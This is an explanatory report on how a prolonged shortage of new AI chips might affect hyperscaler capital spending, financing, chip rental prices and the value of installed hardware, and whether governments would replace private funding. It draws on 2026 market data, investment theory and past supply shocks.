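# Whether a Prolonged AI Hardware Shortage Would Deflate Private Investment or Shift Funding to Governments

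## What is a hardware drought, and who pays for AI today?

A hardware drought is a hypothetical period of several years in which few or no new advanced AI chips reach buyers, while the chips already installed keep running. AI chips are processors built for the huge volume of arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The industry calls these chips' computing power "compute", and companies have bought much more of it every year. In 2026 nine large cloud companies will spend close to a trillion dollars, most of it on data centers and their equipment. If the chips stopped coming, much of that money would have to go elsewhere or stay unspent, and governments that see AI as a source of national power might invest their own money.

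No published study appears to cover this exact scenario. Conclusions about a drought therefore have to be inferred from finance theory, the milder chip shortage of 2026, China's experience under American export controls, and older supply shocks in other industries. Some of these inferences are much firmer than others.

### The flow of new chips and the stock of old ones

A drought stops the yearly flow of new chips but leaves data centers with the chips they already have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of those were running. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by comparing peak operations per second, which is only a rough guide to real performance.) According to Epoch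 AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

At that growth rate, most of the stock is always young. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year and no chip retires, the share of the stock sold in the last *n* years is 1 − *g*^(−*n*). For *g* = 2.5 and two years, that comes to 84%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise states that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. Chips generally last several years, though exactly how many is disputed, so a fleet this young would lose little of its capacity in the first years of a drought. The main loss would be growth, since over three years the stock would stay flat or shrink slightly instead of growing almost sixteenfold.

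AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, could soften the effects of a hardware drought for a while by using a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast from September 2025, estimated that a single leading training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. In principle, a run could therefore grow fortyfold without any new chips. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so that would allow a little over two years of growth at the same pace. No lab could get near this limit, because it would have to rent every AI chip on Earth and switch off everyone else's services. But a lab that can outbid other users could keep scaling for some time after the supply of new chips stops.

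### Three cases

How investors and governments would react depends on how severe the stop is and on what caused it, so it helps to keep three cases apart:

- **Shortage.** Buyers can still get chips, but fewer than they want and at higher prices. This is roughly where the market stood in 2026, when memory in particular was scarce and expensive.
- **Peacetime drought.** New chips all but stop for several years, from a cause that leaves the wider economy intact. Customers can still pay for AI services, and governments can still borrow on normal terms.
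- **War drought.** A war over Taiwan halts chip production there and brings a recession with it. Investors lose money on nearly everything at once, and governments have a war or its aftermath to pay for.

The peacetime drought is the cleanest test because only the chips are unavailable, but it is also the hardest of the three to imagine happening without other disruption. The factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so an earthquake or fire that stopped AI chip production for years would hurt many other industries. An export ban or international agreement aimed only at AI chips would come closer to this scenario.

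### Why supply could fail for years

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips but rely on other companies to make them, and the most advanced chips are mostly made by TSMC of Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that rivals find it hard to catch up because a leading-edge chip factory, or fab, costs tens of billions of dollars, and running one profitably takes specialized know-how that is hard to copy. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, and Wei expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027, and significant capacity only in 2028 and 2029. Replacing TSMC would presumably take longer, since TSMC is an experienced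 company expanding in peacetime with its own engineers. Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs, but a chip designer needs years to get a product working on a different manufacturer's process. TSMC's factory in Arizona doesn't remove the dependence on Taiwan either, because its chips have had to go back there for packaging and testing.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the money for AI passes through a handful of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, rent nearly all of the hardware they use. They rent mainly from hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. They also rent from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, smaller companies that buy AI chips largely with borrowed money and rent them out. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*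 (2026). Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The best single gauge of the money behind AI is therefore their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment.

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts the combined capex of nine cloud companies: those five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu of China. In October 2026 it forecast $957 billion for 2026, a little more than double the 2025 figure, and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The five North American companies accounted for nearly 90% of its August forecast of $886.7 billion for 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*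 (2026). If that split still holds, the Chinese share of the $957 billion is around $100 billion.

TrendForce has raised this forecast repeatedly. Its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026), released in May, gave $830 billion for the same companies and year. TrendForce attributes part of the increase to more expensive components and to suppliers asking for payment in advance, so not all of it buys more computing. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's on its retail business. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, estimates that processors and servers, which a drought would affect directly, make up about 60% of the five American companies' capex this year.

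Until recently the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of this out of their own profits, but that is changing quickly. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It found that operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment, grew about 23% a year while capex grew about 70%. If those trends continue, capex will catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between the two, will fall to zero.

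The third-quarter results were close to what the trend lines projected. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese business news report, lists free cash flow of about −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and −$2.1 billion for Meta, against +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. The combined shortfall was about $26 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the same four companies spent over $210 billion on capex in the quarter. The companies define these items differently, so the comparison is loose, but their own cash still seems to have covered well over four fifths of that spending. They remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life.

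Borrowing fills much of the gap. FactSet finds that new debt at the five American hyperscalers rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. This is more than the cash shortfall alone would suggest, partly because FactSet includes Oracle, which borrows heavily. Most of the visible debt is bonds, which companies sell to investors on public markets. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, notes that private credit plays a growing part too. Private credit means loans from investment funds and other lenders that are not banks. Often a separate company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to the hyperscaler, so that the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

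Hyperscalers have also started selling new shares, which large technology companies had not needed to do for a long time. In June 2026, Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion this way, the largest such deal ever by a listed company, although it intended almost half the money mainly for taxes on employees' stock awards. By early June, the five companies had raised $255 billion from shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

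The independent labs have no established, profitable business to draw on. They have funded themselves by selling private shares to the hyperscalers and to venture capital funds, which back young companies in the hope of a large payoff. Microsoft put over $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, as Carpinelli and colleagues note. OpenAI runs much of its work on Microsoft's cloud, so some of that money returns to Microsoft as cloud fees. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have planned stock market listings, which would let the public buy their shares.

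Sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, also hold shares in the labs. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic. This money is hard to classify as private or public. It belongs to a state, but the funds invest it largely for a return and may well sell for the same reasons as private investors.

### Why the spending depends on growth

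Investors have put up this money because they expect compute to keep growing. The five American hyperscalers have signed about $820 billion of leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centers, according to FactSet. Oracle's leases start between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years and run for 15 to 19 years, which would make little sense if it expected chips to run out in 2027.

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind such bets. More compute has so far made models more capable in a fairly predictable way, and more capable models bring in more revenue. At the time of the forecast, the leading labs' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year. Rising revenue justifies a larger round of investment, which buys more compute. On this path, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025,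 on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast is presented only as an extrapolation. Its figure for the growth of installed computing power, 2.3-fold a year, has if anything proved low, since Epoch AI later counted 2.6-fold growth over the year to late 2026.

Epoch AI also lists what could most plausibly break the trend. Society could change how it coordinates AI development, for example through a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation. The supply of chips or energy could become a bottleneck. The way AI gets made could also shift, for instance if AI systems take over much of the research. Elsewhere, Epoch AI's forecast also lists a general economic downturn and war as outside threats to investment.

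A peacetime drought would start as purely a supply bottleneck, but investors who had paid for growth might lose confidence once growth stopped. A war drought would combine the chip bottleneck with a war and a downturn, making it much harder to tell which of them drove investors away. If AI systems automated research and found ways to get much more out of existing chips, capabilities and revenue might keep rising through a drought, giving investors a reason to stay. Epoch AI thinks compute is the tighter constraint but calls this a key uncertainty.

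### Two questions

It is better to ask separately whether a drought would shrink private investment and whether public money would replace it, because both could happen, or neither.

Private investment could shrink without governments stepping in. Hyperscalers might return the unspent cash to shareholders, venture funds might invest elsewhere, and AI development would get less money. Governments could also add funding while private investors keep spending as before, perhaps because a rival country seems to be getting ahead. State replacement requires both changes, with governments paying for AI development that private investors have stopped funding.

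Capital spending alone cannot show whether a shortage has deflated private investment. If there are no chips to buy, spending on chips falls even when investors are as keen as ever, so other measures are needed too, such as what investors will pay for AI companies' shares and whether they will still lend. Governments cannot buy chips that nobody is making either, but they can pay for time on existing ones, for researchers, or for new fabs that would open years later.

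## What would companies do with their budgets if chips could not be bought?

Spending is price times quantity, and scarcity raises the price of chips while reducing the number companies can buy. Budgets can rise in a shortage because the higher price can outweigh the smaller volume, but in a drought there is so little to buy that budgets probably fall, even at very high prices.

A hypothetical company spends $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it on chips and memory and $40 billion on buildings and power. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

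| | Normal year | Shortage | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chips and memory | 1× | 2× | 3× |
| Volume bought | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| Spending on chips and memory | $60bn | $84bn | $18bn |
| Spending on buildings and power | $40bn | $40bn | $10bn |
| Total | $100bn | $124bn | $28bn |

The least certain assumption is that prices would only triple during the shortage. If they rose tenfold, buying a tenth as many chips would cost as much as before. But new chips compete with those already in use, which outnumber a single year's sales, so a company could rent or buy used chips instead of paying ten times as much for new ones. Used chips would become more expensive too, but buying them only moves money between owners and doesn't increase the industry's spending on new equipment. If no new chips were on sale, companies would spend nothing on them.

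### Memory prices and the budgets of 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 partly shows what companies would do if they could not buy chips. AI servers need DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND flash, which stores data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and packaged with the AI chip. Three manufacturers hold 95% of the DRAM market, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). The bank expected meaningful new capacity only in 2027 and 2028.

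TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) found that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecast a further rise of about 270% in 2026, which would make a sixfold increase in eighteen months. Most of the increase came early. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) lists rises of 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026 and a forecast of only 3–8% for the fourth.

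The big buyers raised their budgets despite the shortage. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $640 billion or more in 2026. By October, Fitzgerald put the figure at $720–740 billion. Higher memory prices explain only part of the increase, since the companies were also building more.

Some of the price rise has not yet reached Nvidia's customers. Nvidia had already agreed prices on existing orders, so it is absorbing higher memory costs for now. It expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) to fall from 74.9% to 71–72% in a single quarter and plans to charge more on new orders, according to *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등* (박, 2026), a Korean news report.

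Estimates differ on how much of the money goes to memory. TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Other estimates are much lower. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Tom's Hardware, put memory at about 8% of hyperscaler spending in 2023 and 2024 and 30% in 2026. The consultancy Deloitte estimates roughly 30% for 2026 and 36% for 2027, and MUFG estimates about a third. The gap isn't explained by TrendForce's inclusion of HBM, which cloud companies mostly buy inside finished AI chips, because Deloitte seems to include it too. TrendForce doesn't describe its method in the release.

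Two rough checks favor the lower estimates. In August, TrendForce forecast capex of $886.7 billion for 2026, and its memory research service DRAMeXchange forecasts about $1.3 trillion for 2027. If memory took 47% of capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, spending on everything else would fall from about $470 billion to about $415 billion, even though the companies plan to build faster in 2027.

The second check uses Nvidia's revenue. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter. About three quarters of that is gross profit, so about 20 cents of each dollar went to Nvidia's margin and not to memory. Alphabet (2026) puts servers and network equipment at about 60% of its technical infrastructure in its June filing. Fitzgerald notes that they took about 65% of its spending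 on such infrastructure in the third quarter. If the other companies divide their spending similarly, at most 40 to 45 cents of each dollar remain for memory and other components. The sources cover slightly different companies and periods, but 47% looks too high for memory's share. A share of around 30% would still be almost four times that of 2024, in a much larger budget.

The 2026 shortage was milder than the one in the example, because volumes still grew, though not enough to meet demand. It shows that large buyers will pay several times more for a scarce part before they cut their orders, but it offers almost no evidence about a collapse in volume. The closest example is small. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

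### Orders that suppliers cannot fill

Companies have signed contracts to buy far more hardware than they have received. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put these purchase commitments at nearly $2 trillion in August, including $811 billion at Alphabet, the largest amount, and $57 billion at Apple.

The totals have grown since. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists $924.4 billion for Alphabet at the end of September and $454.5 billion for Meta. Amazon had $159.6 billion for property and equipment, plus $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. Microsoft published no total. The figures can't be meaningfully added because each company counts differently. Alphabet's increase may also be partly due to a change in how it counts. In its June filing, Alphabet counted contracts with variable terms at their minimum,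 while Sean reads the September filing as using the maximum for its multi-year contracts.

If suppliers couldn't deliver, most of the hardware commitments would probably lapse. Alphabet's September filing describes its commitments as conditional on the other party performing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a buyer can by default cancel an order that the seller fails to deliver and recover what it has paid. The code also excuses the seller from damages if an unforeseen event makes delivery impracticable, though the seller must fairly divide what it can still produce among its customers. Large supply contracts often replace these rules with their own terms, which companies rarely publish. A right to a refund is also worth little if the supplier has spent the money on a factory that no longer works.

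Unlike chip makers, suppliers of power and buildings can still deliver. Alphabet's energy contracts run for up to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity even if it uses less, with substantial fees for leaving early. Landlords can hand over an empty data center on schedule and charge rent for it. According to Sean, leases that had not yet begun at the end of September came to $130.5 billion at Alphabet, $355.7 billion at Meta and $164.9 billion at Amazon. The drop from $40 billion to $10 billion in the example could therefore take years.

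A partial shortage could leave chip designers committed to buying parts they can't use. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts, as 박 reports. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a total of $540 billion when Nvidia's commitments to customers are included. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's processors while Korean factories kept making memory, Nvidia might still have to pay for the memory. It could try to resell that memory, but the price might well have fallen, because AI servers are the largest source of demand for it.

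### Data centers without chips

Alphabet had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September, mostly data centers and equipment still under construction or assembly. Some of these assets are servers awaiting installation, which would become more useful in a shortage. The rest are land, buildings and electrical equipment that would have to wait for chips.

There appears to be no published estimate of what such a site is worth without chips, so the following is inference. An empty building loses little value through age alone, because buildings last much longer than servers. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as giving its servers useful lives of about six years and its data centers seven to 40. But at 4.8% interest, the average rate on the dollar bonds Alphabet sold in early 2026, holding a $10 billion site for three years costs about $1.5 billion, not counting any payments for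 unused power.

In a drought, the larger loss would come from having more space than chips to fill it. In 2026, by contrast, suitable sites and electricity were scarce. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips but worried that customers wouldn't install them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Owners could move old chips into the newest buildings to save power, but that would empty the buildings the chips came from. A site with a large grid connection would probably keep much of its value while buyers expected chips to return within a few years, and lose most of it if they stopped expecting that.

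### Why high values would not bring more investment

Economists usually expect investment to rise when existing assets are worth more than they would cost to replace. The American economist James Tobin expressed this as a ratio, now called Tobin's *q*:

*q* = market value of the assets ÷ cost of replacing them

If a data center full of chips costs $10 billion to build and investors value it at $15 billion, *q* is 1.5 and building another one looks profitable. In the standard version of the theory, a company's investment as a share of its existing capital is (*q* − 1)/*φ*, where *φ* measures how costly it is to expand quickly.

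A shortage breaks the link between *q* and investment by capping investment. Once the year's few chips are sold, a *q* of 1.5 and a *q* of 5 bring the same amount of new capacity. *q* also becomes difficult to measure. It could be very high at the old price of chips, but may be close to 1 at the price a company would have to pay now. In either case the extra value is a scarcity rent, meaning income that owners earn because nobody can reproduce their assets quickly. A high *q* would still encourage investment wherever capacity can grow, above all in chip factories.

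### The value of waiting

Companies could still construct data centers during a chip shortage, so they would have to decide whether to keep building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why they might stop even when a project looks profitable. If a company can't recover its money after building, it has a reason to wait, because building now gives up the chance to decide later with more information.

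Suppose a company can build an empty data center for $10 billion. The building will be worth $16 billion if chips are available again next year and $6 billion if the shortage lasts longer, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now has an expected profit of $1 billion, since the average value is $11 billion. If the company waits a year, it builds only if chips are available again. That gives it a 50% chance of a $6 billion profit, which is worth about $2.7 billion today at a 10% discount rate. Waiting is worth more because the company avoids the $4 billion loss it would take if the shortage continued.

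Epoch AI argues that even in normal times, investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to fund increases of about tenfold, checking the returns before each one. If chips could not be bought, this process would stop, because nobody could make the next increase and learn from its returns.

Companies would also have reason not to wait. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center takes one to two years to build and a very large one two to three, so a company that delays building until chips return may have nowhere to put them. Rivals with finished sites would get ahead. The cheapest compromise is probably to keep securing land, permits and grid connections while postponing construction. Much of the damage would come from uncertainty about when chips will return, since companies that knew the date could time their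 building to match.

Nicholas Bloom's *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009) models how companies respond to sudden rises in uncertainty. They pause investment and hiring, output drops for some months, and then activity rebounds beyond its old level as they catch up. This suggests that much of the investment in buildings would return once chips were available again. However, Bloom's shocks fade within months, and a chip shortage might leave companies uncertain for years.

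### Where the unspent cash would go

If the four largest spenders cut their third-quarter capex of over $210 billion by 72%, as in the illustrative drought, they would leave about $150 billion a quarter unspent. Some of that would not be spare cash, because they had planned to borrow it. New debt equals about a third of the big American companies' capex, so if they stopped borrowing first, they would have roughly $80 billion in spare cash a quarter, or $320 billion a year. This assumes that income from their existing businesses holds up, which is reasonable in a peacetime drought but doubtful in a war.

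**New chip factories.** The most direct response is to pay suppliers in advance to expand, and companies already do something close to it. Alphabet's long-term supply agreements reserve production capacity as far ahead as 2032. Customers have signed long-term agreements worth $100 billion with the memory maker Micron (Shilov, 2026). In November, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the boards that chips sit on, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have also begun talks with Intel about making chips for them (Davison, 2026).

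Time would limit these projects more than money would. Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading an existing fab takes about two years and building a new leading-edge fab takes four to five, including permits. The Kinsus capacity is due only in the third quarter of 2028, and it will be in Taiwan, where a war could stop it. A new fab might also open just as the shortage ended and prices fell, so its owner would want customers to share that risk. Even if they did, the industry would struggle to find enough engineers and machines to use all the spare cash in this example, which is about six times the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to invest in 2026.

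Buyers will take older chips when they can't get the newest. Chinese companies ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which first shipped in 2024, but could secure only a fraction of them, according to Davison. A TSMC shutdown would stop H200 production too, since TSMC makes the chip. Chips designed for older factories elsewhere could help a little. They would use more electricity for the same work, but a company paying for power it isn't using might not mind. TrendForce lists other ways to stretch scarce parts, such as using less memory in each system or building chips with a single AI model wired permanently into the silicon.

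**More efficient software.** If companies couldn't buy more chips, they would expand mainly by getting more work out of the ones they had. Large gains seem possible. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting to improve the cost efficiency of its Muse models more than tenfold within a year, though this is a management forecast made while Meta was still buying new hardware. Efficiency research also needs compute for experiments, and Epoch AI warns that better methods are harder to find with less of it. Companies could pay researchers more and give them a larger share of existing chips, but this seems unlikely to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars.

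Much of the money would therefore probably leave AI and go to lenders and shareholders through debt repayments, dividends and share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. AI spending has recently moved cash in the opposite direction, from investors to companies. Alphabet's board authorized $70 billion of buybacks in April 2025, but the company bought back nothing in the first half of 2026 and sold new shares instead. At the end of June, $69.5 billion of the authorization was still available, so Alphabet could resume buybacks without new board approval.

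## Would the chips already installed become more valuable?

Installed chips would probably become more valuable, perhaps several times more. This is the best reason to doubt that a shortage would make investors abandon AI. Chips wear out slowly and lose value mainly because better ones come out. If better chips stopped arriving, owners could rent out their old ones for longer and at higher prices, so companies that couldn't buy new chips might still earn large profits from the scarcity of those they already owned.

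### What one chip is worth

A chip is worth the income it will bring in over its remaining life, converted into today's money:

*V* = Σ (*p*ₜ − *c*) × *h* × *s*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *p*ₜ is the hourly rent in year *t*, *c* the hourly running cost, *h* the number of hours customers rent the chip each year, *s*ₜ the share of chips still working, and *r* the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand).

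Consider, as an example, an H100 with five years of use left. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts its running cost at about $0.40 an hour and assumes that customers rent it 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. One-year contracts cost about $2.35 an hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The example assumes that the rent falls by 25% a year if newer chips keep arriving, which is close to the average fall between late 2023 and October 2025 in the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

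In the drought case, suppose the rent averages $3.50 in the first year and then holds at $4.70, double its starting level. The doubling is a guess. Both cases assume that 5% of the surviving chips fail each year after the first and use a 10% discount rate.

| Year | Chips still working | Rent if newer chips arrive | Income in today's money | Rent in a drought | Income in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
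| 1 | 100% | $2.35 | $10,900 | $3.50 | $17,300 |
| 2 | 95% | $1.76 | $6,600 | $4.70 | $20,700 |
| 3 | 90% | $1.32 | $3,800 | $4.70 | $17,900 |
| 4 | 86% | $0.99 | $2,100 | $4.70 | $15,400 |
| 5 | 81% | $0.74 | $1,100 | $4.70 | $13,300 |
| Total | | | $24,500 | | $84,600 |

The chip is worth about three and a half times as much in the drought as in the normal case. Even if rent stayed at $2.35, the chip would be worth about $41,400, or 69% more than in the normal case, because rent would not decline as it usually does. A shorter drought would raise the chip's value less. If new chips returned after three years and rents fell straight to where they would otherwise have been, the chip would be worth about $59,000.

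### The dispute over depreciation

Companies record depreciation in their accounts instead of using this formula. They deduct an equal share of the chip's purchase price from profit for each year of its expected life. A chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, reduces profit by $6,667 a year if depreciated over six years and by $13,333 a year over three. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, claimed in 2025 that big technology companies write off AI chips too slowly and so overstate their profits. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) contrasts that claim with the rise in chip rents in 2026.

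Physical wear gives Burry's argument little support. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight years. Falling rental prices support Burry better. Renting an H100 without a long contract cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 by early 2025. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 will earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. On these figures, six years is a reasonable useful life, but equal yearly depreciation charges put too little of the cost in the early years, when the chip earns most.

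Burry's argument depends on newer chips making older ones uncompetitive, so it would be much weaker during a shortage. It could suddenly become strong again when production resumed, because chip designers would presumably have kept working while the factories stood idle, and the first new chips might be several years ahead of the old ones.

### Rents in 2026

In 2026 rents for old chips rose when they would normally have fallen. The price of a one-year H100 contract climbed from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand for AI services and to expensive memory, which raised server prices so much that some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. A prolonged hardware shortage would also limit new installations, but on a larger scale. The data don't show how much of the rise in rents came from each cause.

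Chip rents kept rising for much of the year. On Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, the H100's hourly rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to 정. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) reports that rent for even the A100, launched in 2020, rose 20% between March and September. The share of listed A100s in use went from 74% to 90% over the same period, even though providers listed 13% more of them. By late October, every Nvidia model in Ornn's series cost more to rent than in January, according to Sternstein (2026) in *Charts of the Week*. Sternstein was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but also concedes that A100 and H100 rents had spent most of their history below the path that six-year depreciation implies.

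Rental prices for newer chips also rose. Renting a B200 at short notice cost 28% more in November than in May, according to figures from the price-data company Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. (The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.) Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and only 14% for 24-month contracts. Buyers who expected a long shortage would have bid up the longer contracts just as much, so most buyers probably expected the shortage to ease within a year or two. In a prolonged shortage they would no longer expect that, and prices for long contracts might then rise the most.

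The market seemed to turn in late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to a summary in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Burry responded that if the report was right, the decline had only begun.

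SpaceX, which rents out chips from its large AI data centers, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* included brokers' accounts of AI companies that had rented too much.

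Other data still showed rental prices rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists gains of 2.1% for the H100 and 14.7% for the H200 in the week to November 28. Rental indexes often disagree because they measure different things. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One week's change in a single index is therefore weak evidence of a trend. The reported fall in multi-year contract prices is harder to dismiss, but it covers only some chip models, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX's prices for large training clusters were still rising.

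财联社 attributes the November fall to new American export controls, which left more chips in the United States, and to expensive financing and slow data center construction, which reduced what AI companies wanted to rent. Parekh also cites a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. A drought would remove that new supply and leave data centers short of chips, but it wouldn't make financing cheaper, so rents could still fall if AI companies ran out of money.

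### Who would collect the extra rent

The owner of a chip doesn't always receive the scarcity rent. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs rent their largest clusters on four- to five-year contracts. If the price is fixed, the lab gets the benefit until the contract ends, either by using the chips at the old price or by renting them to someone else. Some customers were already subletting in early 2026. Owners with short contracts would gain sooner. SpaceX, for example, could raise its prices within months, because either side can end its contracts on 90 days' notice.

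*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that rents normally have a ceiling, because customers won't pay more than it would cost to buy chips and produce the same computing themselves. In a shortage they would lose that option, and the ceiling would presumably rise to whatever the computing was worth to them. Hyperscalers that use their own chips would collect no extra rent, but they would have hardware their rivals couldn't buy.

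### Disk drives in 2011 and cars in 2021

Floods in Thailand in October 2011 stopped production at many of the factories that made hard disk drives and their parts. Western Digital, whose factories flooded, shipped about 58 million drives in the quarter before the disaster and about 29 million in the next. Its gross margin rose from about 20% to 32%, but its net profit fell from $239 million to $145 million because it sold so few drives and had to pay for the damage. Its rival Seagate lost much less production. Seagate's gross margin also rose from about 20% to 32% over those two quarters, then reached 37% in the following one, by which time its quarterly profit had grown from $140 million to about $1.1 billion. Both companies were taking over competitors at the time, which may have helped keep prices high.

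Carmakers ran short of ordinary computer chips in 2021. General Motors sold about a quarter fewer vehicles in the United States than in 2018, the last year before a long strike and then the pandemic disrupted its sales. Its adjusted operating profit still rose from $11.8 billion to $14.3 billion, and its margin from 8% to 11.3%. The company's finance arm, which lends to car buyers and owns the cars that customers lease, more than accounted for the increase. Its profit rose from $1.9 billion to $5 billion, partly because used cars had become so valuable. American consumer prices for used cars rose 37% that year.

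The used-car market is a better guide to a prolonged chip shortage than Seagate is. Seagate profited because it still had drives to sell, whereas Nvidia would have almost no new chips to sell. Owners of installed chips would be more like GM's finance arm, which gained on vehicles it had already bought. But both shortages eased within a few years, and GM still made millions of new vehicles, so neither case shows how long customers would keep paying if the supply of new chips nearly stopped.

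### Failures, customers and price caps

Chip failures seem unlikely to erase the gain. The most quoted figure comes from Meta, which counted 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine a year per 100 chips, but Zeoli explains that a restart fixes most memory errors. Replacements are rarer. Staff at Delta, a supercomputer run by an American university center, replaced six cards among 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. The yearly replacement rates were 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s.

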